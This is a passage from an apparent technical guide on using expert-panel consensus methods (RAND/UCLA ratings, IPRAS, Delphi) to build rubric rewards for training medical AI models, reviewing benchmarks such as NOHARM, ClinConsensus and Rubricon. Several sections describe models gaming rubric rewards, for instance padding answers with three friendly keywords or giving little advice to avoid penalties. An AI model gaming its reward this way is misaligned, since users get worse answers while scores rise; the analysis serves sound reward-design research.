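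This is the best evidence that such a panel can be right before trial results are available. But the 44 scenarios covered only about 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and the ratings for the rest remained untested. Researchers may also run trials on the patients whose treatment is easiest to define, and panels may judge treatment for those patients more accurately than for others. Two of the three researchers, Chassin and Park, had helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

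*Validity of Criteria Used for Detecting Underuse of Coronary Revascularization* (1995) tested ratings of necessity by following 671 heart patients who met a panel's criteria for necessary revascularization. Of those who had the procedure within a year, 9% died, compared with 16% of those who didn't. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for social and clinical risks, but doctors may have avoided operating on patients who were frail in ways the records didn't capture. The comparison also included only patients who met the criteria, so it suggests that the procedure helped them but can't show that it would have helped other patients less, which is the distinction the criteria are supposed to make.

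A panel can make two kinds of error, and it helps to measure them separately. When criteria are used to detect overuse, sensitivity is the share of truly inappropriate operations that they flag, and specificity is the share of all other operations that they do not flag. *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* (Shekelle, 2001) applied these measures to coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy, because there had been no empirical evidence on the method's sensitivity and specificity.

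An invented example shows why sensitivity and specificity both matter for a rubric. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate behaviours would make an answer worse. A panel with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 8 of those 10, but also 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so more than half of the resulting penalties would apply to harmless behaviours. Calculating these figures for a real panel requires a standard for which behaviours actually make answers worse, and agreement between panels doesn't provide one.

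Correct ratings can also become outdated. After the carotid trials, the number of operations doubled in the United States, and *Revisiting the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy* reports a new panel's ratings of 1,557 scenarios. Rubric developers should record the date of each rating and the studies it was based on, so they know which criteria to send back to a panel when the evidence changes.

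### What a rubric panel should rate

These tests concern what happens to patients who undergo a procedure. A rubric panel instead has to judge whether an answer should contain a given item. Medically correct advice can still make an answer worse, for example by taking up the reader's time.

The question and the scale therefore need new wording. Developers could ask, "For the people likely to send this prompt, how much better or worse would an answer be if it did this?" A 1 would mean much worse, a 5 no real difference and a 9 much better, with a separate option for "can't judge". For the parent whose two-month-old baby has a fever, a panel might give these ratings:

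| Behaviour | Medically correct? | Effect on the answer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent in the first few sentences to get the baby seen urgently | Yes | The parent knows what to do | 9 |
| Suggests keeping a written record of temperatures | Yes | Adds length for little benefit | 4 |
| Says that viruses cause most childhood fevers | Yes | May reassure the parent into waiting | 2 |
| Recommends a cold bath | No | May distress the baby and delay care | 1 |

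A panel that rated only medical correctness would approve the first three behaviours in the table. Asking about the answer as a whole distinguishes between them. It also identifies possible penalties, because a behaviour with a low median is one the answer should avoid. Panellists should rate the behaviour itself, as in the table, because a low rating for "does not recommend a cold bath" would be easy to misinterpret.

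The instruction to imagine an average doctor also needs an equivalent for AI rubrics. Winslow, Solomon and colleagues (1991), in *The Appropriateness of Carotid Endarterectomy*, found that 9.8% of patients had a stroke with lasting effects or died after the operation. They concluded that where complications were at least this common, surgery wasn't justified even for patients with an appropriate reason for it. Similarly, "gives the right paracetamol dose for the child's weight" might be a good criterion for a model that calculates doses reliably. If the model often makes mistakes and the grader misses them, training may reward dangerous answers. Panellists should know roughly how reliable the model and the grader are before they rate such a criterion.

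Ratings of separate items also don't determine the form of the finished text. Chrouser and colleagues turned their panel's ratings into a flowchart for hospital staff, but decided that the first draft had limited clinical use because it gave wide ranges of acceptable bladder volumes and no guidance where the panel was uncertain. They then chose specific cut-offs within those ranges, based on practice at their own hospital, and revised the chart through interviews with 33 clinicians, who wanted it short and clear.

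Rubric developers can run a similar test before the meeting ends. They can write an answer that does everything the panel has rated 7 or higher, show it to the panellists and ask what they would cut. If the referral for the baby is now in the fourth paragraph, the panel can discuss which items pushed it down and privately re-rate them.

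## Deciding which criteria enter the reward

After the last round, the developer uses the ratings for each criterion to decide whether to include it in the rubric. A criterion with the same nine ratings can qualify under one rule and fail under another.

### Classifying the ratings

Fitch and colleagues classify each item by its median rating and by how widely the ratings spread:

- appropriate: a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement
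- uncertain: a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement
- inappropriate: a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement

On a panel of 8 to 10 people, disagreement means at least three ratings are from 1 to 3 and at least three are from 7 to 9. The threshold rises to four ratings at each end on panels of 11 to 13, and to five on panels of 14 to 16. According to *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives*, these are the most widely used definitions.

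Suppose nine panellists rate four behaviours for the woman with the leftover amoxicillin:

| Behaviour | Ratings | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Names fever, pain in the side or vomiting as reasons for same-day care | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | Appropriate |
| B. Advises a urine test before any antibiotic | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain |
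| C. Suggests taking the leftover tablets back to a pharmacy | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 6 | 0 | 4 | Uncertain |
| D. Gives her a dose for the leftover tablets | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | Inappropriate |

A majority vote would put B in the rubric, because five of the nine panellists rated it 7 or higher. That is only 56%, so a 70% threshold, which a Delphi study might set, would exclude it. The RAND/UCLA rule would also exclude it, but on the grounds that three panellists think the advice would make the answer worse. If the four panellists who rated B below 7 had given it 4, 5, 6 and 6, support would still be 56%, but the RAND/UCLA rule would class B as appropriate.

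A keep-or-delete vote would also hide the difference between C and D, because it would reject both. The panel is lukewarm about C but thinks D would do harm, so only D should carry a penalty.

With an even number of panellists, the median can be 6.5. Fitch and colleagues report that most researchers count this as appropriate, which favours doctors' freedom to use a procedure, while others count it as uncertain. *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data* counts it as appropriate and acknowledges the bias this creates. Rubrics should count 6.5 as uncertain, because a language model has no clinical freedom to protect and most rubrics already reward too many additions.

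### The IPRAS test

Counting ratings at each end works less well when the panel's size isn't a multiple of three. Three ratings are 38% of an eight-member panel but only 30% of a ten-member one, so the larger panel reaches disagreement more easily. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore developed a test that works for any size of panel, the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry (IPRAS). Fitch and colleagues set it out as follows:

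1. Find the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The distance between them is the interpercentile range (IPR).
2. Find the midpoint of that range. Its distance from 5, the middle of the scale, is the asymmetry index.
3. Calculate the threshold: **IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry index**.
4. If the IPR is larger than the IPRAS, the panel disagrees.

Fitch and colleagues calculate percentiles as Microsoft Excel does. For B, the 30th percentile lies 0.4 of the way from the third rating to the fourth, and the 70th lies 0.6 of the way from the sixth to the seventh:

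- 30th percentile = 3 + 0.4 × (5 − 3) = 3.8
- 70th percentile = 7 + 0.6 × (8 − 7) = 7.6
- IPR = 7.6 − 3.8 = 3.8
- midpoint = (3.8 + 7.6) ÷ 2 = 5.7
- asymmetry index = 5.7 − 5 = 0.7
- IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 3.40

Because 3.8 is larger than 3.40, B counts as disagreement, as it did under the counting rule. A's ratings have an IPR of 1, below their threshold of 7.6, so A does not count as disagreement. The threshold is adjusted for symmetry because a wide range centred on 5 reaches towards both ends of the scale, while a range near one end means that panellists differ only in how strongly they support or oppose the item.

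The Madrid researchers chose the constants 2.35 and 1.5 because they best reproduced the counting rule's results. The two rules gave different results for 96 of the first 5,566 items, and 75 of these counted as disagreement only under the IPRAS test. In one example, six of twelve panellists gave ratings of 1 to 3 and the other six gave ratings of 6 to 8, but this did not count as disagreement under the counting rule because only two ratings were above 6. Investigators who looked at such cases thought the IPRAS results made more sense. Their judgement is reasonable, but nobody has shown that using the test leads to better medical decisions.

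Both rules still have a sharp cut-off. If the panellist who gave B a 3 had given it a 4, there would be no disagreement under either rule, and B would become appropriate. *Selecting home care quality indicators based on the Resident Assessment Instrument-Home Care*, a Swiss study, divides the IPR by the IPRAS, where a result above 1 means disagreement. This ratio is worth publishing for every criterion because it shows readers which decisions were close. B's ratio is 1.12, and would be 0.83 with the changed rating.

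A stricter rule for disagreement can remove penalties that nobody opposes. The German study counted disagreement when at least 20% of ratings fell outside the third of the scale that contained the median, but it applied this rule only to items with high medians. If a developer applied it to D, the ratings of 4 and 5 would count as disagreement, although no panellist wants the answer to include a dose.

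### From class to reward

The simplest way to turn these classes into a rubric is to give each one a different role in the reward:

| Panel's judgement | Role in the reward |
|---|---|
| Appropriate | Earns points |
| Inappropriate | Loses points |
| Uncertain | No entry |
| Appropriate and necessary | Mandatory |

Rewarding appropriate behaviours is the easiest step to defend, because the panel has judged that they make the answer better. But the ratings aren't weights, because a median of 9 means the benefits greatly outweigh the harms, not that the behaviour matters more than one with a median of 7. If a developer used medians as weights, two routine reminders rated 7 would earn 14 points together, more than an urgent referral rated 9.

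*First, do NOHARM* is a precedent for scoring both good and bad behaviours. An AI system makes an error if it omits an appropriate action or recommends an inappropriate one, and the error counts for more if the possible harm is severe. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, and recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A rubric that penalised only inappropriate recommendations would therefore be dangerous, because a model could avoid the penalties by giving very little advice.

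How well a penalty works also depends on the scoring formula. The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give adds points when a response avoids the penalized item, then divides by the total weight. The standard formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts points when a response includes the item, divides by the positive weights alone, and raises any negative result to zero.

| Answer | Points for avoiding D | Points lost for D |
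|---|---|---|
| Includes A, avoids D | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 |
| Includes A and D | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Includes neither | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Includes D but not A | 0 | −2 ÷ 3, raised to 0 |

Subtracting points increases the penalty for giving the dose in an answer that names the warning signs. But an answer that leaves out the signs scores zero whether or not it gives the dose, so the reward can't teach a model to stop giving the dose until the model has learned to name the signs. Letting scores fall below zero would fix this.

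Under either formula, an answer can offset a penalty by earning points elsewhere. The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are stronger because each one cancels all the points for a group of criteria. With these clauses, adding a needless high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 when the researchers grouped the criteria without them. A penalty that strong needs to be based on a reliable judgement, but the three panels in Shekelle and colleagues' study agreed only moderately well on which care was inappropriate.

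Leaving uncertain behaviours out of the reward fits what "uncertain" means in clinical studies. *Management of anterior cruciate ligament revision in adults*, a consensus study on repeat knee surgery, explains that "uncertain" is not a negative recommendation and doesn't rule out the treatment for a particular patient. Penalising B would therefore misrepresent the panel as much as rewarding it would. But a behaviour can be classed as uncertain because the panel is lukewarm about it, as with C, because the panel is divided, as with B, or because many panellists couldn't judge it and rated it 5. Developers should record which reason applies, because a divided panel may need a different response from a lukewarm one.

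Some researchers reconsider uncertain items. The German researchers revised and discussed items with high medians but also disagreement. In the Swiss study, only the uncertain items were discussed and re-rated. This saves time, but misreadings go undiscovered when the first ratings happen to agree. The neck pain panel described earlier found new disagreements at its meeting that it could have missed if it had discussed only uncertain items.

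### Mandatory criteria

An appropriate behaviour also counts as necessary if its median rating on the separate necessity scale is at least 7, without disagreement. Fitch and colleagues suggest that almost all appropriate heart bypass operations may be necessary, but most appropriate diagnostic endoscopies may not be. Most appropriate rubric criteria are probably not necessary either, since many things improve an answer without being essential to it.

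*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows one way to make a criterion mandatory. If an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward becomes zero. In an answer about the feverish baby, advice about feeds and thermometers could not then make up for a missing referral.

This protection has two drawbacks. If a model includes the referral in only 5% of its answers, and training compares 16 answers at a time, about 44% of these groups will contain no answer with the referral. Every answer in those groups would score zero, so the model would learn nothing from comparing them. The grader's mistakes also do more harm. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of the criteria an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer has a 14% chance of scoring zero when there are five mandatory criteria. Developers should make very few criteria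 mandatory, and check the grader on those first.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a milder alternative, which divides each rubric into two to five groups of criteria and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the model has a 10% chance of meeting all the other criteria in a group, learning to meet the remaining one earns, on average, a tenth of the group's points. The model therefore gains little from meeting the easy criteria in a group it usually fails. The larger of the study's two models scored 45.8 on the clinicians' criteria when trained with the full method, compared with 29.5 when trained with ordinary summing.

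But points from different groups still add up, so the model can make up for failing one group by scoring well on others. Even with the full method, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 2.2 points. When a sick baby needs a referral, it is safer to set the whole reward to zero if the response leaves it out.

### What happens to contested advice

The main objection to choosing criteria by consensus is that it favours bland ones, and Sul and Kim's results did not rule this out. Advice that makes an answer excellent is often more specific, which gives experts more to disagree about. If the panel drops such advice, the model earns no reward for following it.

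Training studies support the second half of this argument. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided rubrics into aspects of quality and found that scores on some aspects fell as the total rose. Models favoured the aspects that had the most criteria, and aspects missing from the rubric created a gap between the reward and the answers' true quality. A better grader doesn't close that gap. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models, judges working without the rubric lowered their overall ratings by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale with a weak grader and by 0.95 with a strong one.

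But Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics came from an automated generator, so the study shows that gaps can do damage but doesn't show that panels create them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also provides some evidence against the charge that consensus criteria are bland. The separate clinicians' consensus criteria that exposed the damage detected problems that the case-specific lists missed. The researchers used these criteria for testing, though, and training a model on them might expose gaps in them too.

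Leaving B out creates a small gap of this kind, because the model could recommend a urine test to every woman with these symptoms, or to none, without changing its reward. There are three ways to deal with such a criterion without imposing the majority's view.

It is often best to specify which patients the advice is for. A panel that splits over urine tests in general might agree on "says that she needs a urine test if she is pregnant". However, conditional criteria can confuse graders. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a criterion about what an answer should say if it mentions that lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is an essential medicine. One answer never mentioned this, so the criterion didn't apply, but the grader failed it anyway. Developers can avoid some of these errors by checking the condition themselves. If the prompt says that the woman is pregnant,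 the rubric for that prompt can require the test. If the prompt doesn't say whether she is pregnant, the answer should state the condition, as in the example above.

Another option is to reward an answer for telling the reader that doctors disagree. This is honest, but a vague sentence such as "opinions vary, so speak to a professional" could earn the credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" in studying whether graders still pass a criterion after the evidence it requires is removed from the answer. A criterion that asks for both views and the reasons for them would be harder to satisfy vaguely, but also harder to grade. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 36% of 53,447 wrongly awarded credits, the grader gave credit when only part of a compound requirement was met. It is therefore better to write a separate criterion for each view.

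Rewarding uncertainty can also make urgent advice worse. One of Tkachenko and colleagues' prompts describes a friend whose throat is swelling after he ate peanuts. A draft criterion required answers not to say for certain whether this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The criterion favoured an answer that said the reaction "could be anaphylaxis" over one that said it was, although the physicians' rubric scored the more definite answer higher. The panel should therefore rate "tells her that doctors disagree about urine tests" like any other candidate criterion. Some panellists may think that a woman in pain doesn't need to hear about the debate.

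Finally, the developer can leave B out of the reward but keep a record of the ratings, the reasons and the specialties behind them. A grader can then check how often the model recommends the test before and after training. If the share rises from 30% to 90%, training has made the model favour one side of a question that the panel left open, and the developer can ask the panel whether to limit the behaviour. Recording dissent won't prevent the change, but it takes little work and helps the developer decide which behaviours to check.

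### Testing criteria on real answers

A criterion that every answer already meets doesn't affect training, however strongly the panel supports it. For such cases, *RuACT* (2026) adds finer criteria, which a language model proposes from the prompt and the original criterion. The method keeps up to three that some answers pass and others fail. The original and new criteria share the original weight, so the topic's total weight doesn't increase. For A, a finer criterion might require the warning signs to come before the advice about pain relief. The new criteria make the answers' scores differ again, but no expert has approved them, so a panel should at least check a sample.

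Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that a criterion's points show how much it should count, not how well it distinguishes between answers. They use a method from exam design to estimate each criterion's difficulty, which is how good an answer has to be to have a reasonable chance of passing, and its discrimination, which is how sharply that chance rises with quality. On hard criteria in medicine and science, their reward gave results 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary training. They could also grade only the most informative half of the criteria with almost no loss. But the method assumes that better answers are more likely to pass each criterion, which may not be true when one criterion requires more detail and another requires brevity.

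Graders can also be unreliable in ways that repeated grading won't reveal. In Tkachenko and colleagues' tests on professional tasks, the grader's verdicts matched on 97.2% of criteria across repeated runs, but its kappa with expert verdicts was only 0.58, so it was often repeating the same mistakes.

*Rubricon* itself is an automatic way of writing rubrics and removing criteria that score answers badly. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the system picks one, adds missing criteria and then prunes the list. To decide what to prune, it compares answers from a stronger and a weaker model:

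**strong–weak edge = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate**

*Rubricon* removes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10, or if a language model judges that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy it. Suppose the weaker model always recommends a urine test, and the stronger one does so in two of its five answers. B's edge would be 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so *Rubricon* would remove B.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to rank answers from eight other models, then comparing the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. These are the results before and after the first round of pruning:

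| Type of task | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, consulting and physics | 0.358 | 0.405 |
| Shopping, DIY, gaming and food | 0.376 | 0.354 |
| Finance and law | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Health | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.408 |

Pruning shortened the average rubric from 31.0 criteria to 26.7, but agreement rose only slightly overall and fell for consumer tasks. After a second round of adding and pruning, the average correlation was 0.428, 9% higher than the 0.393 for the best competing method, but the rankings still differed considerably from the experts'.

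The researchers also trained a model on 1,204 health prompts. On 500 other prompts, it scored 0.739 against physicians' criteria, compared with 0.708 for the same model trained with the best competing method's rubrics. The difference was 0.0315, or 4.5%, and it was similar when two other graders scored the same answers. This is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't show how much pruning contributed, because the researchers didn't train a model on the unpruned rubrics.

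The peanut example shows both the benefit and the danger of pruning. Removing seven criteria, including one that rewarded uncertainty about anaphylaxis, raised the correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.420 to 0.925. But the system also removed criteria against reassuring the user that the friend could safely stay at home and encouraging him to walk or exercise. Tkachenko and colleagues explain that all the sample answers passed three of the removed criteria, and that future answers were unlikely to contain those mistakes.

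Removing criteria that every answer passes is a sensible way to shorten a rubric for comparing finished models. In training, however, removing a penalty for dangerous reassurance would leave nothing in the reward to discourage the model from starting to give it. Developers should keep safety penalties that the panel supports, even if every answer passes them today, because keeping them requires little beyond the grading.

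The strong–weak edge can also mislead because it depends on so few answers. *Rubricon* uses five from the stronger model and three from the weaker one. If all eight pass except one from the stronger model, the edge is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is enough to remove the criterion. Stronger models can also share a fault, such as burying the referral under explanation, and a criterion that correctly penalizes it would then have a negative edge. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the finished rubrics.

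Developers can use the same kind of test without letting it make the decision. They can grade a few dozen answers, ask clinicians which are better and whether the grader's verdicts are right, and then look at each criterion the panel has approved:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every answer passes | Keep safety criteria; consider finer versions of the others |
| No answer passes | Check the wording and the grader, then keep the criterion if both are sound |
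| Better answers fail more often | Show the panel the answers and ask it to rate the criterion again |
| The grader and clinicians often differ | Rewrite the criterion and ask the panel to rate the new wording |

Repeating the test during training is worthwhile because pass rates change as the model learns. A criterion that no answer passes at first has no effect until some answers pass it, and it may then become one of the most useful in the rubric.

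## How medical AI rubrics have been agreed so far

Developers of medical AI benchmarks often say their criteria come from expert consensus. This can mean that a panel rated every criterion twice, or that one doctor wrote a criterion and a second doctor raised no objection. Anyone who wants to reuse the criteria as a training reward has to find out which process the developers used, and the paper's methods section is usually the best place to look.

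### Seven questions about a claimed consensus

The steps of the Delphi and RAND/UCLA methods suggest what to look for:

1. Did the raters all work from the same summary of the evidence?
2. Did each of them rate privately, before learning what the others thought?
3. How many people rated each criterion?
4. Did they then see the group's ratings and reasons?
5. Did they rate again afterwards?
6. Did the organisers fix the rule for keeping a criterion before they saw any ratings?
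7. Did they report who dissented and who dropped out?

The RAND guidance by Khodyakov and colleagues gives more detail on appraising Delphi panels, and the ACCORD guideline covers how to report a consensus study.

Papers tend to lead with the total number of experts, which is the wrong number for answering the third question. *First, do NOHARM* had a panel of 29 physicians, but only three rated the options for each case. For *ClinConsensus*, 141 physicians built the cases, but the basic arrangement was one author and one reviewer per case.

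A missing second rating isn't always a serious fault, because Dalkey's experiments suggested that agreement in a single private round can be informative. But a single round can't reveal that two raters understood a criterion differently. A missing decision rule is more serious, because people outside the group can't tell how a disputed criterion got onto the list.

### Three experts for each item

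The NOHARM researchers built 100 cases from requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models proposed good and bad recommendations for each case, 17,278 in total. A physician, with help from two language models, merged those that meant nearly the same thing, which left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Physicians checked that each of these was clinically plausible.

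Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option for a case without seeing each other's ratings, giving 12,747 ratings of 4,249 options. Their nine-point scale combined the RAND/UCLA question about benefit and harm with the World Health Organization's grades of harm. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 stood for moderate harm, 7 and 3 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for uncertainty. Unlike ordinary RAND/UCLA ratings, these show how much each action matters.

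The researchers called an option's ratings concordant if they lay within two points of each other. Among appropriate and inappropriate options, 95.5% had concordant ratings, and in 84% the three ratings were identical or nearly so. The physicians agreed closely for people who hadn't conferred, but the study's design contributed to this. Any three ratings from 7 to 9 are within two points of each other, so physicians who agreed only that an action was worth taking counted as concordant. The figure also leaves out uncertain options, where many disagreements would fall. Ratings of 2, 5 and 8, for example, have a median of 5, which the usual RAND/UCLA rule treats as uncertain. And a case could enter the benchmark only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations, which probably excluded many cases that specialists argue about.

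NOHARM uses the RAND/UCLA scale but not the full procedure, since its methods section describes no evidence summary, feedback, meeting or second rating. Three raters also can't meet the disagreement rule for a nine-member panel, which requires at least three ratings at each end of the scale. The IPRAS test works for any number of raters, but with three it can miss a serious objection. Ratings of 1, 8 and 9 have an interpercentile range of 3.2, below the threshold of 5.05, so the test finds no disagreement even though one physician thinks the action could cause severe harm. A nine-member panel split the same way, with three 1s, three 8s and three 9s, would show disagreement under both rules. NOHARM's own range test would mark the ratings of 1, 8 and 9 as discordant, but the methods section doesn't describe how the researchers handled discordant options.

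The researchers were stricter about severe harm. Unless all three physicians called an error severe, its grade dropped to moderate and its weight in the main score fell from 24 to 8. They explain that judgements of severe harm are noisy, and the rule stops one physician from dominating the score. But it also lets one physician who disagrees cut an error's weight by two-thirds. If each physician had an 80% chance of recognising a truly severe error, and they judged independently, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). On a nine-member panel, the figure would be 13%, so a developer shouldn't copy a unanimity rule from a small panel to a large one.

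The physicians graded the harms, but the researchers chose the weights. They tried many combinations for mild, moderate and severe errors, and settled on 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stayed stable around those values. This is a reasonable way to choose weights for ranking models. Used in a reward, though, the same weights would penalize one severe omission as much as 24 mild ones, and the methods section does not describe physicians considering whether that was right.

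NOHARM also includes uncertain options in its main score. Each has a weight of one-third, so a model that recommends many of them scores slightly lower. The raters were told to ignore financial cost, and the researchers note that many wasteful actions were classed as uncertain. A similarly small penalty in a training reward might also discourage padding, but it would apply to options that experts disagree about too.

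Gong and colleagues also used three experts for each criterion, but asked them a simpler question, whether to keep or delete it. Their criteria list what a doctor should ask during a simulated consultation. A language model drafts the criteria from the case and a database of clinical guidelines. Other models score the drafts for relevance, coverage, repetition and clarity, check that they include the main warning signs, and send weak ones back for revision. The three experts then vote independently and can add written comments. A criterion stays if at least two of them vote to keep it.

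This decision rule is clear, but with only three votes, the result depends a lot on which experts are chosen. If 60% of all suitable experts would keep a criterion, a majority of three chosen at random would reject it 35% of the time, and a majority of nine would still reject it 27% of the time. The larger panel makes a much bigger proportional difference when experts agree more. If 80% would keep the criterion, three would reject it 10% of the time and nine only 2%. Across more than 60,000 criteria, that difference could affect thousands of decisions. Gong and colleagues don't report how many criteria their experts deleted or how often the vote was two to one, so readers can't tell how many decisions were close.

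The wording can also change after the vote. The researchers merge overlapping criteria and revise the rest to reflect the experts' comments, but they mention no second vote. Suppose two experts vote to keep "asks about current medicines", and one comments that blood thinners matter most. The final criterion might be "asks whether the patient takes a blood thinner, and at what dose". This may well be an improvement, but nobody has voted for it. A second vote on only the reworded criteria would fix this with little extra work.

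### Criteria settled without a vote

*ClinConsensus* describes no vote in its account of how physicians wrote the criteria, despite its name. The developers gave every case 30 criteria because most cases in a pilot had needed between 28 and 32. A physician other than the author reviewed each case, but some reviews were more thorough than others. In the largest team, which wrote about 1,800 of the 2,500 cases, senior physicians examined a 10–30% sample of each author's work in depth. A smaller team checked the content of about 80% of its cases. Senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening.

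The paper does use the word "consensus" for its 73 shared criteria, which came from existing evaluation measures, interviews with experts and earlier research. Physicians consulted these criteria when they wrote a rubric, but didn't have to apply them all. Some are specific and useful, such as one that requires warning signs at the beginning of an answer if the reader might need emergency care. Others would probably have failed a vote on whether a grader could check them. One is whether the system has a way to collect feedback from users, which nobody can tell from an answer. Another is whether the suggested measures are unlikely to cause harm, which leaves the grader to make a judgement that experts should have made in advance.

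The developers also had physicians write their own answers to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them, a test worth repeating for other rubrics. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Across the whole benchmark, the 11 language models that the developers tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, although the automatic grader was stricter than physicians were when grading the same kind of answers.

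If experts leave out two-thirds of the list when they answer the question themselves, many of its criteria probably aren't necessary in the RAND/UCLA sense, although these physicians may have written briefly or forgotten things that a good answer needs. A model trained on the whole list would learn to include much that the physicians leave out. Before choosing mandatory criteria, a panel could read a few physician-written answers and ask whether each missing item made the answer poor.

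The models met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across many cases, such as disclaimers and general points about communication, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of a particular case. They seem to have less room to improve on the shared criteria, which are the ones a panel could most easily rate.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents CSEDB, a benchmark with 17 indicators for safety and 13 for effectiveness. A committee of seven senior clinicians, three medical informatics experts and two language model specialists chose the indicators over three rounds of consultation. Delphi studies also use several rounds, but here each round had a different purpose. The committee screened the indicators in the first, considered their relevance and weights in the second, and confirmed the list in the third. The methods section doesn't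 report whether anyone rated the same list twice, whether members gave their opinions privately, how much agreement an indicator needed or whether anybody objected.

CSEDB improves on NOHARM in one respect, because the committee itself set the weights, from 1 to 5, according to clinical risk. But its consensus covers only the 30 indicators, which are broad headings such as fatal drug interactions. Thirty-two specialists then developed and reviewed 2,069 questions and the detailed standards for scoring each answer.

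Experts who agree on a heading may still disagree about whether an answer satisfies it. Five oncologists judged whether answers met CSEDB's 411 detailed criteria. Their agreement averaged 0.625 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 0.5. For *ClinConsensus*, the average between two groups of physicians was 0.772. The two studies used different answers and criteria, so the gap may not mean much, but a score of 0.625 suggests that a reward based on the oncologists' verdicts would be noisy.

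NOHARM's physicians had a more concrete task, which was to judge whether an answer included a particular test, drug or referral. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.784, and the automatic grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Developers who publish a consensus list should also report how well experts agree when they apply the criteria, since a criterion with unanimous support is of little use if experts can't tell whether an answer meets it.

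### A Delphi study of a general framework

*Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more formal procedure for choosing a much shorter list of criteria. MedGPTEval has 16 general indicators, such as accuracy, empathy and recognition of key information, for judging any medical conversation. Experts in medicine and engineering drafted them from a literature review. Two clinicians, two computer specialists and a specialist in medical management then took part in a Delphi study. The organisers collected their opinions, revised the indicators, returned anonymous feedback and repeated the cycle until all five agreed.

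The study differs from the larger benchmarks partly because five people can go through 16 indicators several times but not 60,000. It was also narrower than a Delphi panel that rates importance, because the organisers asked for opinions on style, ambiguity and readability. The experts may therefore have spent more time editing the indicators than judging how much each one mattered. A process that stops only at unanimity has no natural way to record disagreement, and the methods section doesn't give the number of rounds or identify the indicators that caused difficulty.

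Some of the agreed indicators would make poor training criteria. An answer earns two points for "social decorum" if it matches at least three friendly keywords, and a model in training would soon learn to include three. Two other indicators reward information the question doesn't call for, which would probably worsen the loss of conciseness that Mahmoud and colleagues measured. The developers designed the indicators for doctors scoring 34 cases, where neither problem matters much. But they also give any answer that contains a medical error zero for the whole medical part of the score, and that rule would work well in training.

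The choice of indicators also affected which chatbot won. On the longer conversations, Dr PJ came first with 13.95 points out of 16, ahead of ChatGPT with 13.41. ChatGPT scored slightly higher on medical ability (6.30 to 6.25), but Dr PJ won because of the indicators for social skills and handling of context. On the case reports, Dr PJ also led on medical ability. Dr PJ, one of the three chatbots, was developed by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose researchers helped to build the benchmark. The doctors who scored the answers didn't know which chatbot had written them, so favouritism in the scoring is unlikely to explain the result.

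MedGPT, a medical model from the Chinese company Medlinker, scored highest on CSEDB, beating the next best model by 15.3%. Nine of the paper's authors work for Medlinker. The paper credits three of them with the work on data standardisation and risk modelling, which was also the field of the committee's three informatics experts, so company staff may have sat on the committee. A model built for medicine may simply be better at it, but readers can't rule out that the criteria favoured MedGPT. A developer who reuses the criteria should add an eighth question to the checklist, asking whether anyone who chose the criteria also had a model to score.

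### Expert criteria inside the training loop

The five benchmarks described so far test finished models. APTER, a training method that Wang and colleagues developed at Ant Group, instead uses expert criteria to produce the reward. Experts first arrange reusable criteria in a hierarchy. The mathematics hierarchy has 103 criteria in 24 categories, and physicians built a separate hierarchy for medicine. For each prompt, the system selects the criteria that apply, and language models turn them into specific rubric items. Other language models then merge, check and revise these items. For the feverish baby, a reusable criterion such as "recognises when symptoms need urgent care" might become "tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently".

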